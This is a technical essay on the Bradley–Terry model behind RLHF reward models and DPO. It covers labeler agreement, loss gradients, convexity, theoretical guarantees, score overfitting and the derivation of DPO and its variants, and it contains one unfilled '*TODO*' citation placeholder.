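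When a labeler ranks three responses, multiplying the probabilities of the three pairwise results gives some probability to patterns that a ranking can't produce. The three pairs have eight possible patterns of results. Six are rankings, and the other two are cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. If the three scores are equal, each ranking should have a probability of 1/6, but multiplying three probabilities of 1/2 gives 1/8, which leaves a total probability of 1/4 on the two cycles.

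The Plackett–Luce model avoids this by treating a ranking as a series of softmax choices, first the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on, so the probabilities of all possible rankings add up to 1. The order of any two responses still follows the Bradley–Terry formula. If labelers rank as Plackett–Luce describes, the InstructGPT loss therefore targets the right scores, even though it overstates how much evidence each ranking provides. This makes the loss easier to defend as a way of estimating scores than as a likelihood of the labelers' rankings.

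### How good were the labels and the reward models?

| Work | What judges did | Loss | Judgements collected | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Picked the best of four | Four-way softmax | 5,000 for the main style results, up to 60,000 for summaries | About 60% among the researchers (25% by chance) |
| Böhm and colleagues | Rated summaries one by one | Squared error or pairwise logistic | Five ratings for each of 2,500 summaries | Not given |
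| Stiennon and colleagues | Compared two summaries | Pairwise logistic | 64,832 comparisons | 72% among labelers (50% by chance) |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranked four to nine responses | Pairwise logistic on every pair | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | 72.6% among labelers (50% by chance) |

The first summarization reward model was trained on about 10,800 comparisons and the last on about 65,000. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the data approached the accuracy of a single labeler. On news articles, which were not in its training data, it matched labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, while labelers matched one another 66.9% of the time.

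The reward model also picked up a bias towards length. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model preferred the improved versions. When the edit shortened the summary, the reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted the choices of the labelers it had trained on 72.4% of the time. To test it on new people, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and accuracy fell only to 69.6%. The first figure is almost the same as the rate at which labelers agreed with one another, though that doesn't necessarily mean the reward model had learned everything there was to learn.

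The rate at which labelers agree doesn't show how close InstructGPT's reward model came to the highest possible accuracy. If every pair is equally contested, labelers who agree 72.6% of the time each side with the majority about 84% of the time, so a perfect reward model, which always picks the majority's choice, would match 84% of labels. If instead 45% of pairs are obvious to everyone and the rest are coin tosses, labelers still agree 72.6% of the time, but a perfect model would match only 73% of labels. InstructGPT's reward model was more than ten points below the limit in the first case and close to it in the second. Several labels on the same pairs would help to decide which case is closer to the truth, but most comparisons had only one labeler because of cost.

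That also limits what these projects could show about the Bradley–Terry model. The model predicts that 73% of judges will prefer a response that scores one point higher, and testing this requires comparing predicted shares with actual ones. Accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher, so for the same scores it would be identical under any link function that rises with the gap. Ouyang and colleagues tried different sizes, starting points and learning rates for their reward model, but they don't describe trying a different link function.

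### The missing name and the missing lapse rate

All these papers use the Bradley–Terry formula from 1952, but they don't name it where they introduce their losses. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues don't cite Bradley and Terry either, and describe the loss as a cross-entropy or in terms of log odds. Christiano and colleagues had named the model in 2017 and explained its link to the Luce–Shepard rule and to Elo ratings. The 2022 InstructGPT paper gives a formula with σ and a short explanation of log odds, but doesn't point readers to the literature on when the formula fits.

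The name Bradley–Terry was back in use by 2023 at the latest. Banghua Zhu, Jiantao Jiao and Michael Jordan used it that January in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, which analyses the method statistically, and the paper that introduced DPO used it in May. Such work proves results about how preferences arise, so it needs an explicit model of the judge. Engineers who only want a trainable reward don't need one, which may be why the name dropped out, though none of the papers discusses this.

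The lapse rate was also dropped. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, but neither the four-way softmax nor the later pairwise losses include such a term. None of the papers explains the omission, and the researchers may have found the term unnecessary. Without it, if 5% of the labels on a pair are mistakes, the loss is lowest when the two rewards differ by 2.94, however bad the worse response is, whereas the 2017 formula would not limit the difference.

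### Anthropic, shared code and default settings

Anthropic, which several former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, adopted the same loss that year. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), the researchers called the reward model a "preference model" and trained it with the loss log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)), which equals −log σ(r_good − r_bad). They found that learning from ranked preferences did much better than imitating good examples, and that its advantage grew with model size. This experiment compared kinds of training data, and the researchers did not test alternatives to the logistic curve.

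Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then used preference models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their first round, they gathered about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, and their researchers agreed with the crowd workers only about 63% of the time. They brought back the Elo comparison from the 2017 explanation, converting a score gap of 1 into about 174 Elo points. A later section covers calibration, or whether the scores of such models match people's actual choices.

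The method could have spread through the researchers these papers had in common. Three of the 2017 paper's six authors, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, also co-wrote Ziegler's. Six of Ziegler's eight authors co-wrote the summarization paper. Four of that paper's nine authors then co-wrote InstructGPT, as did Jan Leike, another author of the 2017 paper. Amodei and Brown helped found Anthropic and co-wrote both of its papers. Amanda Askell, the first author of Anthropic's 2021 paper, also co-wrote InstructGPT, which lists Anthropic as her new employer.

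Shared authors don't prove that the loss spread through personal contact. Böhm and colleagues, whose paper had no author in common with OpenAI's, arrived at the same pairwise formula in Darmstadt at about the time of Ziegler's project. Logistic losses were standard in machine learning, so someone who wanted to train a network on pairs could have chosen one without having heard of the robot experiments. For OpenAI's own papers, the citations establish where the loss came from, because each team says whose procedure it followed.

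Outsiders could also adopt the loss from released code and data. Ziegler and colleagues released code for training reward models, along with some of their labels, and Stiennon and colleagues released their 64,832 comparisons. Askell and colleagues used the summarization data as one of their tests. In 2022 Anthropic published its helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which each record consists of a chosen and a rejected response. This format cannot record a tie, a degree of confidence or a second rater's judgment. The data can still be used to train a reward model with a probit or margin loss, but it lacks much of the information that some alternatives to Bradley–Terry would need.

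By 2023 open training libraries had made the loss a default setting. Hugging Face's TRL library includes a reward trainer that computes −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the chosen score minus the rejected score, with an optional margin. Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat does the same calculation. The chatbot code of ColossalAI, another open library, offered a choice between −log σ(Δ), with a reference to the InstructGPT paper, and log(1 + exp(−Δ)), with a reference to Anthropic's 2022 paper. These two formulas are mathematically equal, so their results could differ only by rounding.

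InstructGPT's success plausibly did the most to make this loss the default, though this is an inference. Labelers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large, so people who wanted the same result had good reason to copy the whole procedure. But that comparison tested everything at once, including the sample answers, the labelers, the reinforcement learning and the KL penalty. It gave developers evidence that a system using this loss worked well, but no evidence about how the same system would have done with a different loss.

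## What makes the loss easy to train with?

The loss is simple to compute, behaves well during training, and works when most responses appear in only one comparison. Developers who copied it without testing alternatives therefore still had practical reasons to be satisfied with it. But most of these advantages come from training on the reward gap, and other functions of the gap share them.

### How hard each pair pushes

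Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights in many small steps. The influence of each pair depends on the slope of the loss, meaning its derivative with respect to the reward gap Δ. The loss is L = log(1 + exp(−Δ)), and differentiating gives

dL/dΔ = −exp(−Δ) / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = −1 / (1 + exp(Δ)) = −σ(−Δ).

The slope is negative, so widening the gap lowers the loss. Its size, σ(−Δ), is the probability the model gave to the option the judge didn't choose. If the model gave the judge's choice a 73% chance, the slope is −0.27. The table compares this slope with those of two earlier losses, the margin loss max(0, 1 − Δ) and the 2017 loss with its 10% lapse rate.

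| Reward gap (chosen minus rejected) | Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice | Slope, Bradley–Terry | Slope, margin loss | Slope, 10% lapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | −0.993 | −1 | −0.107 |
| −1 | 0.269 | −0.731 | −1 | −0.606 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 | −1 | −0.450 |
| 1 | 0.731 | −0.269 | corner | −0.250 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 | 0 | −0.006 |

When the network scores a pair in the wrong order, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the score gap approaches 1 in size as the error grows, but never exceeds it. A pair in the right order by 5 points has almost no effect, so training concentrates on the pairs that the network still misorders or barely separates. With squared error on numerical ratings, the gradient grows without limit, reaching 20 for a prediction that is off by 10, so a few extreme ratings can dominate a training step.

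With the logistic curve, the slope of the loss is bounded, as it is for the margin loss. With the normal curve, the slope keeps growing roughly in proportion to the score gap on a misordered pair.

The limit applies only to the gap. The push on the weights also depends on how strongly they affect the two scores:

∇L = −σ(−Δ) × (∇r_chosen − ∇r_rejected),

where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the weights. Nothing in the loss limits the second factor.

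### Convex in the gap, but not in the weights

The loss is convex in the gap Δ because its slope always rises as Δ increases, from −1 towards 0. A straight line between any two points on its graph therefore never passes below the graph. The second derivative, σ(Δ)σ(−Δ), is positive everywhere and largest at Δ = 0, where it is 0.25. If no small step lowers a convex function any further, it has reached its lowest value.

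The gap is one score minus another, so the loss is also convex in the scores. If each score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the loss is convex in those weights as well, and fitting them is ordinary logistic regression. A neural network multiplies weights together, so the loss is no longer convex in the weights. Suppose a tiny network scores a response as a × b × x, where a and b are weights and x is 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. The gap is then ab. If both weights are 2 or both are −2, the gap is 4 and the loss is 0.018. Halfway between, both weights are 0 and the loss is 0.693, whereas a convex function could be no higher than 0.018 there. The slope with respect to each weight is also zero at that point, so training that started there would never change the weights.

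Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small linear layer, called a head, that turns the model's final internal representation of the text into one number. Fitting the head alone is therefore a convex problem, but training the rest of the network is not.

Many losses on the gap are convex. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) sets a general condition that the logarithm of the preference probability is concave in the gap, which is equivalent to the loss being convex. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy it, as do two older models that allow ties. The margin loss is convex too. The 2017 loss is not, because its slope falls from −0.107 at a gap of −5 to −0.606 at −1, and the slope of a convex function never falls as the gap increases. Dropping the lapse rate restored convexity, although the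 researchers who dropped it didn't give this as a reason.

### One line of code, one number per response

Because the loss is a standard classification loss, machine-learning libraries already include it. Lambert's example code computes it in one line by passing the difference between two scores to a library function for log σ.

The library function avoids a numerical problem. Scores of 100 and 99 have a gap of 1, and the model should give the first response a 73% chance. The original formula, however, requires exp(100), which is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, and the largest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Working with the gap avoids this, and a further rearrangement makes the loss safe for large negative gaps too:

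L = max(0, −Δ) + log(1 + exp(−|Δ|)).

This equals the original loss and never raises e to a positive power. The normal curve has no such short formula, and computing its logarithm accurately far from zero takes more care. This advantage is specific to the logistic curve, but it is small because a library's programmers need to solve the problem only once.

Comparisons also don't require judges to agree on a rating scale, but the probit and margin losses can use the same labels.

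In use, a reward model scores one response at a time, so ranking 16 responses takes 16 passes. A network that takes two responses together and predicts the winner would need 120 passes to cover every pair, and its predictions might form a cycle or change when the two responses swap places. Comparing separate scores prevents both problems, because the scores have a fixed order and swapping the responses only reverses the sign of their difference. It also allowed InstructGPT to score each of nine responses once and compare them in 36 pairs. These advantages come from giving each response a single score, whatever the link function.

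### Why one comparison per response can be enough

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025, conference version) contrasts reward modelling with chatbot arenas, where people compare the answers of competing language models. One arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model on average, which is plenty for estimating a separate strength for each model. In theory, estimating separate strengths for N items compared at random takes at least around N log N comparisons, but a typical reward-modelling dataset with N responses has only about N/2. With 100,000 responses, it would have about 50,000 comparisons, while separate estimates would need something like a million.

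Reward models avoid the shortage by not estimating a separate strength for each item. In 1973 the statistician A. Springall proposed a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which an item's score is a weighted sum of its features. Every comparison then helps to estimate the same few weights.

Suppose, for instance, that judges care only about factual errors and that a response's score is −w times its number of errors. A developer collects 100 comparisons between 200 different responses, and in each pair one response has exactly one more error than the other. If judges pick the more accurate response 73 times, the best-fitting w is log(73/27), or about 0.99, with a standard error of about 0.2. The data determine w fairly well even though no response appears twice. The model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. For example, it predicts that a response with no errors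 will beat one with two errors 88% of the time.

A neural network does the same with features it computes from the text, and every pair adjusts weights that all responses share. The scores are therefore only as good as the features. If judges in the example also cared about tone, an error count would miss it, and more comparisons wouldn't help. A probit model could use sparse comparisons in the same way, so this advantage isn't specific to the logistic curve.

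### What the theorems guarantee

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. They prove that the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons, so four times as much data halves the error. They measure the error only in directions that the comparisons cover.

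Their bound on the error also contains the factor 2 + exp(M) + exp(−M), where M limits the size of the rewards. This is about 5 when M is 1 and about 150 when M is 5. The factor is the reciprocal of the loss's second derivative at a reward gap of M. At large gaps the logistic curve flattens out. Nearly all judges then choose the same response, so their choices contain little information about the exact size of the gap.

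Even with accurate weights in this sense, choosing the response with the highest estimated score can work badly, because the estimates may be much too high for responses that the data hardly cover. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which this policy falls short of the best average reward by at least 0.1, however many comparisons (n) it learns from. A pessimistic version, which lowers each estimate to allow for its uncertainty, has a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues think InstructGPT's KL penalty has a similar benefit.

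"Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons" proves that InstructGPT's method of splitting rankings into pairs converges to the right weights under the Plackett–Luce model, though with large samples it uses the data less efficiently than the full Plackett–Luce likelihood.

Real reward models are neural networks and not weighted sums of fixed features, and the theorem of Sun and colleagues moves a step closer to them. It concerns a network that receives an embedding, a list of d numbers representing a prompt and response, and returns a score. They measure how far the predicted preference probabilities are from the true ones by a KL divergence with a cap B, so that one disastrous prediction can't make the average infinite. With enough comparisons, this error is at most

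C × B × L × log²(n) × n^(−k), where k = (1 + α)β / ((1 + α)β + d).

L is the depth of the network and C is a constant that doesn't depend on n. The number β describes how smoothly the true reward varies with the embedding, and α, between 0 and 1, describes how rarely judges are almost unanimous. The error bound goes to zero as n grows.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The embedding is known and fixed, and it contains everything that determines the true reward.
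- The true reward is smooth, and the comparisons seldom involve near-certain preferences.
- The network has weights no larger than 1, most of them zero, and a depth and width that suit the amount of data.
- Training gets close to the lowest loss that any such network could reach.

Developers usually train the whole language model along with the head, which changes the embedding, and the theorem doesn't cover that change. It also assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. And since the error is an average over comparisons like those in the training data, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be accurate on the unfamiliar responses a language model may produce during reinforcement learning.

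The rate is also slow when the embedding dimension d is large. With β = 2 and α = 1, k is 4/(4 + d). Ignoring logarithms, halving the bound takes 4 times as many comparisons when d is 4 and about 67 million times as many when d is 100. Language model embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so the bound can't explain why reward models learn from tens of thousands of comparisons. Real networks may do much better than this worst case if meaningful text occupies only a small part of the embedding space, which Zhu and colleagues think is usually true.

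Getting accurate reward gaps from accurate probabilities is also difficult. The bound on the error in the gap, which holds only for a large part of the embedding space, involves dividing by p(1 − p), where p is close to the true preference probability. This multiplies the error by 4 when p is 0.5 and by 101 when p is 0.99, so Sun and colleagues advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

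Such guarantees also exist for curves other than the logistic. Luo and colleagues prove one for deep networks under any link function that meets their concavity condition, including the normal curve. They bound the regret, which is the reward lost by choosing the response that the learned model scores highest instead of the best one. Their proof assumes a fixed set of possible responses with enough comparisons linking them, so it fits a choice among a few options better than open-ended writing, where almost every response is new.

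In simulations with two options, 16,384 comparisons and judges that followed either the Bradley–Terry or the Thurstone model, regret fell as networks grew, then rose when they became too large. Under both models, a wide range of network sizes came close to the minimum regret. The labels came from the same model that the network assumed, so these simulations show how well networks learn when that model is correct, but not whether people choose that way.

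Luo and colleagues also show that their bound on regret is tighter when preferences are clear. Without any assumption about clarity, the bound is proportional to the cube root of the squared error in the scores. As preferences become clear-cut, it approaches the squared error itself. For a squared error of 0.01, the bound falls from 0.22 to 0.01, before constants.

### Scores that can grow without limit

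When several judges label the same pair, their disagreements keep the reward gap finite. But most training pairs have only one label, so a large enough network can rank every pair as labeled, even when the label is wrong. Statisticians call such data separable. Scaling up the scores then always lowers the loss, as with the error-free synthetic judge of 2017, so no finite gap minimizes it.

The shrinking slope slows this growth. If training widened the score gap directly, at a speed equal to the slope, going from 0 to 10 would take about 145 times as long as going from 0 to 5. Training usually stops long before the scores become very large, and Lambert reports that most developers train for only one pass over the data.

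Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) show in *Iterative Data Smoothing* how this growth can do harm. In their example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. With probability 0.73 the first option beats the third, and the best-fitting gap between them is infinite. With probability 0.27 the third option wins, the gap is infinite in the other direction, and a policy that trusts the scores picks an option with a true reward of 0. They also prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons there is a problem with three options in which, at least 9% of the time, the fitted scores' expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount.

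They regard this weakness as the root cause of the overfitting that InstructGPT's developers saw after one pass through the data and linked to repeated updates on the same responses. However, each option in the example has its own score, while a network's shared weights limit how far a single label can move one response's score. The mechanism is plausible for real reward models, but the size of its effect can't be judged from the three-option example.

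Their remedy gradually replaces the yes-or-no labels with probabilities from the reward model itself. A label of 0.9 instead of 1 makes the best gap between scores log 9, about 2.2, so training no longer pushes the scores apart without limit. They report better results than with standard training, both in simulations of this kind and with neural networks.

Any link function that approaches certainty without reaching it, including the normal curve, has the same problem. The margin loss avoids it, but the score gaps it produces don't measure how strongly judges agree.

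### No common zero across prompts

The loss pushes the chosen response's score up by σ(−Δ) and the rejected response's score down by the same amount. These pushes cancel in the average of the two scores, so the zero point for each prompt depends on the network's weights and is not set by the loss.

Luo and colleagues handle this in their theory by requiring the rewards for each prompt to add up to zero. That is easy for a short list of possible responses but impractical for every text a language model could write. Without such a step, a developer has no sound basis for a rule such as showing users only answers that score above 2.

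Comparing answers to different prompts would connect the zero points, and in the full version of their paper Sun and colleagues argue that it would also make labels more reliable. They prove that if each prompt's responses have scores spread symmetrically around a single peak, two responses to different prompts differ more in score, on average, than two responses to the same prompt. This helps because judges make fewer mistakes when the scores are further apart. In one of the paper's calculations, with normally distributed scores and Bradley–Terry judges, raising the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to about 3.2 increases the share of correct labels from 67% to 84%.

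This is in tension with the advice to compare responses that are close in reward. Wide gaps make it easier to learn which response is better, while narrow gaps make it easier to learn by how much. The proposal also assumes that people compare a poem with tax advice by the same rule they use for two poems, which the proof doesn't test. Changing the link function wouldn't fix the missing zero point, since any loss that depends only on the gap between rewards leaves it undetermined.

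## Does direct preference optimization depend on the Bradley–Terry model?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The derivation works because comparisons leave the zero point of each prompt's scores undetermined, which is also why developers can't compare scores across prompts. It requires that each response has one score and that the likelihood depends only on the difference between two scores, but it doesn't require the logistic curve.

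### From the reward to the policy and back

For any given reward, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a best policy with a known formula. Take a single prompt, and write E_π for the average over the responses that a policy π produces. The best policy maximizes

E_π[ r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ].

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into one logarithm:

−β E_π[ log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ) ].

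The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1 over all responses. Let Z be their total. Dividing each product by Z gives a proper probability distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the quantity to maximize becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*),

where KL(π ‖ π*) is the KL divergence of π from π*. Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

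Rafailov and colleagues ran this formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z is a sum over every text that the language model could write, so nobody can compute it. But it is the same for every response to the prompt, and subtracting response B's reward from response A's removes it:

Δ = β log(π*(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π*(B) / π_ref(B)).

The last step puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula, replaces the unknown π* with the language model in training, π, and takes the negative logarithm:

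loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] ).

Computing the loss on a pair takes four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the model being trained and under the frozen reference policy. Training starts from a copy of the reference policy, so at first the implied reward gap between the two responses is 0 and every pair has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693.

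Suppose the reference policy assigns A probability 0.2 and B probability 0.1, A's reward is 1 point above B's, and β is 0.5. Under the reference policy, A is twice as likely as B. The optimal policy multiplies this ratio by exp(1/0.5), or 7.39, which makes A 14.8 times as likely. The difference between the logs of the two ratios, log 14.8 − log 2, is 2, and multiplying it by β recovers the reward gap of 1.

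Converting the rewards to a policy and back doesn't recover the rewards themselves. Let A's reward be 1, and let B and all other possible responses have a reward of 0. Then Z is 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8, or 2.28, and the optimal policy writes A 64.9% of the time and B 4.4% of the time. The expression β log(π*/π_ref) gives 0.59 for A and −0.41 for B. Both are too low by 0.41, which is β log Z. Rafailov and colleagues prove that using this expression for the reward loses no generality, because any reward function takes the form β log(π/π_ref) after a suitable shift for each prompt, and such shifts change neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy.

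In DPO, β sets how far the policy must move from the reference model to account for judges' choices, and no longer weights a separate penalty. If 73% of judges prefer A to B, the best-fitting policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by 2.72 when β is 1 and by 7.39 when β is 0.5.

### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They compared it mainly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for training language models on human preferences.

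In one task, the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than PPO, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. For Reddit summaries, the models trained on the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. In a dialogue task, DPO did about as well as choosing the best of 128 responses with a reward model, which takes far more computation.

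People also compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's and chose DPO's 58% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figure was 47% with a simple prompt and 54% with a prompt that also asked about conciseness. DPO's advantage over PPO was therefore modest and depended on the judge.

The experiments supported leaving out reinforcement learning, but they provide little evidence about which curve to use. Rafailov and colleagues didn't try DPO with a different curve. In the film-review task, the classifier always labeled the more positive continuation as preferred, so the labels contained no errors for a curve to describe, as with the synthetic judges of 2017.

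### Which assumptions does the derivation use?

The derivation assumes nothing about how judges choose until its last step. The exponential in π* comes from the KL penalty and doesn't depend on how people choose. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the formula for the reward gap doesn't restrict developers to the Bradley–Terry model. Any likelihood that depends only on the gap yields a loss without Z.

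The probit model puts the probability that a judge prefers A to B at Φ(Δ / (√2 s)), where s measures the noise in each score. The probit version of DPO is therefore

loss = −log Φ( (β / (√2 s)) × ( log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] ) ).

The noise and the penalty weight β appear only as a ratio, so assuming noisier judges has the same effect on training as choosing a smaller β.

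In the example above, the gap between A and B is 1 under every model of the judge. The models differ only in the choices they predict from it:

| Model of the judge | Loss when the judge prefers a response | Predicted chance that the judge prefers A at a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | −log σ(Δ) | 73.1% |
| Probit, with √2 s = 1 | −log Φ(Δ) | 84.1% |
| Bradley–Terry with a 10% lapse rate | −log[0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05] | 70.8% |
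| Rao–Kupper, with ties | −log σ(Δ − log 3) | 47.5% (41.5% ties) |
| Davidson, with ties | log[1 + exp(−Δ) + 2 exp(−Δ/2)] | 38.7% (47.0% ties) |

Chen and colleagues built and tested the two versions with ties, which use the models of Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970). Rao and Kupper assumed a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. Davidson made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of preferring each response. The settings in the table make two equally good responses tie half the time. When the label is a tie, both losses pull the gap towards zero. *TODO* (2024) also extends DPO to ties.

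Plain DPO needs a winner in every pair. The developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs in which neither response was clearly better. Chen and colleagues tested whether such pairs are useful in translation and summarization. They picked out near-equal pairs automatically, using a translation metric or an earlier DPO model, and labeled the slightly better response as the winner for plain DPO. Adding these pairs made plain DPO worse at almost every distance from the reference policy, but the two versions of DPO that allow ties could use them without getting worse. The experiments show that the derivation carries over to other likelihoods in practice. They don't measure how often people regard two responses as equal, because no person declared the ties.

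The log Z term does not cancel in a likelihood that depends on one response's absolute score. Suppose judges see a single response and approve of it with probability σ(r). In the example, A's reward is 1, so 73.1% of judges should approve of it. But β log(π*/π_ref) gives only 0.59 for A, which corresponds to 64.3%. Correcting this requires log Z, which a developer would have to estimate for each prompt. The same difficulty arises if judges can reject both responses as not good enough, since that choice depends on how good the responses are and not only on the gap between their rewards.

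The assumption of a single score comes from the KL-penalized objective, which includes a reward for each response before any model of the judge is added. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) likewise attributes the reward gap between two responses less to the Bradley–Terry model than to the decision to maximize a reward, which requires ranking all responses on one scale.

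Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO has the same optimal policy as reinforcement learning on a Bradley–Terry reward model, even if judges don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that the loss has a minimum. If the model is wrong about the judges, both methods make the same mistake.

### A family of losses

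Tang and colleagues generalize the derivation. They start with any suitable function f of the reward gap and replace the gap with β times the difference in log-ratios, as DPO does. The policy that minimizes the resulting loss is the optimal policy for the reward function that minimizes f. They require f to slope downwards at a gap of 0, so that training starts by moving the chosen response ahead. DPO and two other published methods are special cases:

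| f(Δ) | Method | Effect once the gap is wide | Pull towards the reference policy near the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 + exp(−Δ)) | DPO | Widens it ever more slowly | 0.5 |
| max(0, 1 − Δ) | SLiC | Stops at 1 | None |
| (Δ − 1)² | IPO | Draws it back to 1 | 1 |
| exp(−Δ) | New | Widens it ever more slowly | 1 |
| max(0, 1 − Δ)² | New | Stops at 1 | 1 |
| 1/(1 + exp(Δ))² | New | Widens it ever more slowly | 0.5 |

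The SLiC row is a simplification. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the original method uses the model's log-probabilities without subtracting the reference policy's, and adds a term for imitating good responses.

The last column comes from approximating each loss near a gap of 0, where training starts. There f(Δ) is roughly f(0) + f′(0)Δ + ½f″(0)Δ². The linear term pushes the policy toward the chosen response, and the squared term holds it near the reference policy. The strength of the squared term relative to the linear term is β times |f″(0)/f′(0)|. Tang et al. don't list the probit loss, but it meets their conditions, and its ratio is 0.80. By this measure, DPO needs twice the β of IPO for the same pull toward the reference policy.

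Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model to judge pairs of summaries and used its judgments as ground truth. They then trained policies with each loss at a range of β values. As the policies moved away from the reference policy, their summaries first improved and then got worse. All six losses reached similar best results at similar KL divergences. The two squared losses did best at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. This difference is larger than the approximation predicts, presumably because the losses also behave differently at wide gaps. In another test, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

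This is good evidence that DPO's results didn't depend on the logistic curve, though only for summarization and with automatic judges. It also revealed a limit to the derivation. The KL penalty applies to the responses the policy generates, while all these losses act on the responses in the dataset. The two kinds of restraint agree at the optimum and near the reference policy. In between, lowering the loss need not lower the KL divergence, and Tang and colleagues found that the connection weakened as policies moved further from the reference.

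### What the logistic curve adds

The Bradley–Terry model links judges' preferences to the policy by a simple rule that the probit model lacks. In DPO, the worth of a response, as Bradley and Terry defined it in 1952, is (π/π_ref)^β, up to a constant that cancels. In the example, the worths are 1.80 for A and 0.66 for B, and 1.80 / (1.80 + 0.66) is 73%. If β is 1 and judges prefer A at odds of 3 to 1, the best policy triples the reference policy's odds of A against B.

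The gradient is simple too:

∇loss = −β σ(−Δ) × ( ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) ).

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the same weight σ(−Δ) as in reward models. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model could degenerate without this weight. This result supports weighting pairs by how badly the model predicts them, which a probit loss also does, though without an upper limit on the weight.

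The logistic curve also extends easily to rankings. Rafailov and colleagues derive a DPO loss for the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of softmax choices. Z cancels again because each choice has the same factor of Z^β in its numerator and in every term of its denominator. Z would also cancel in a probit model of rankings, but the probability of a ranking of many responses would be a multidimensional integral with no simple formula.

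### Near-certain preferences

In an October 2023 paper, Azar and colleagues objected that DPO can override the KL penalty. If all judges prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry gap between A and B is infinite, and the optimal policy never produces B, however large the penalty's weight β is. Most training pairs have only one label, so even a preference shared by 80% of judges looks unanimous.

They also question the aim of maximizing log odds, even with plenty of labels. Moving a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 73% adds one point of reward, and so does moving it from 99% to 99.6%.

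The alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), defines a response's reward as the probability that judges prefer it to a response drawn at random from the source of the training data. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so the rewards of two responses can differ by at most 1. The table shows how much each method's optimal policy multiplies A's odds against B when A and B are the only responses and are sampled equally often for the training data.

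| Judges who prefer A | DPO, β = 0.5 | DPO, β = 5 | IPO, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 7.3 | 1.22 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 81 | 1.55 | 2.23 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 2.51 | 2.66 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | 2.72 |

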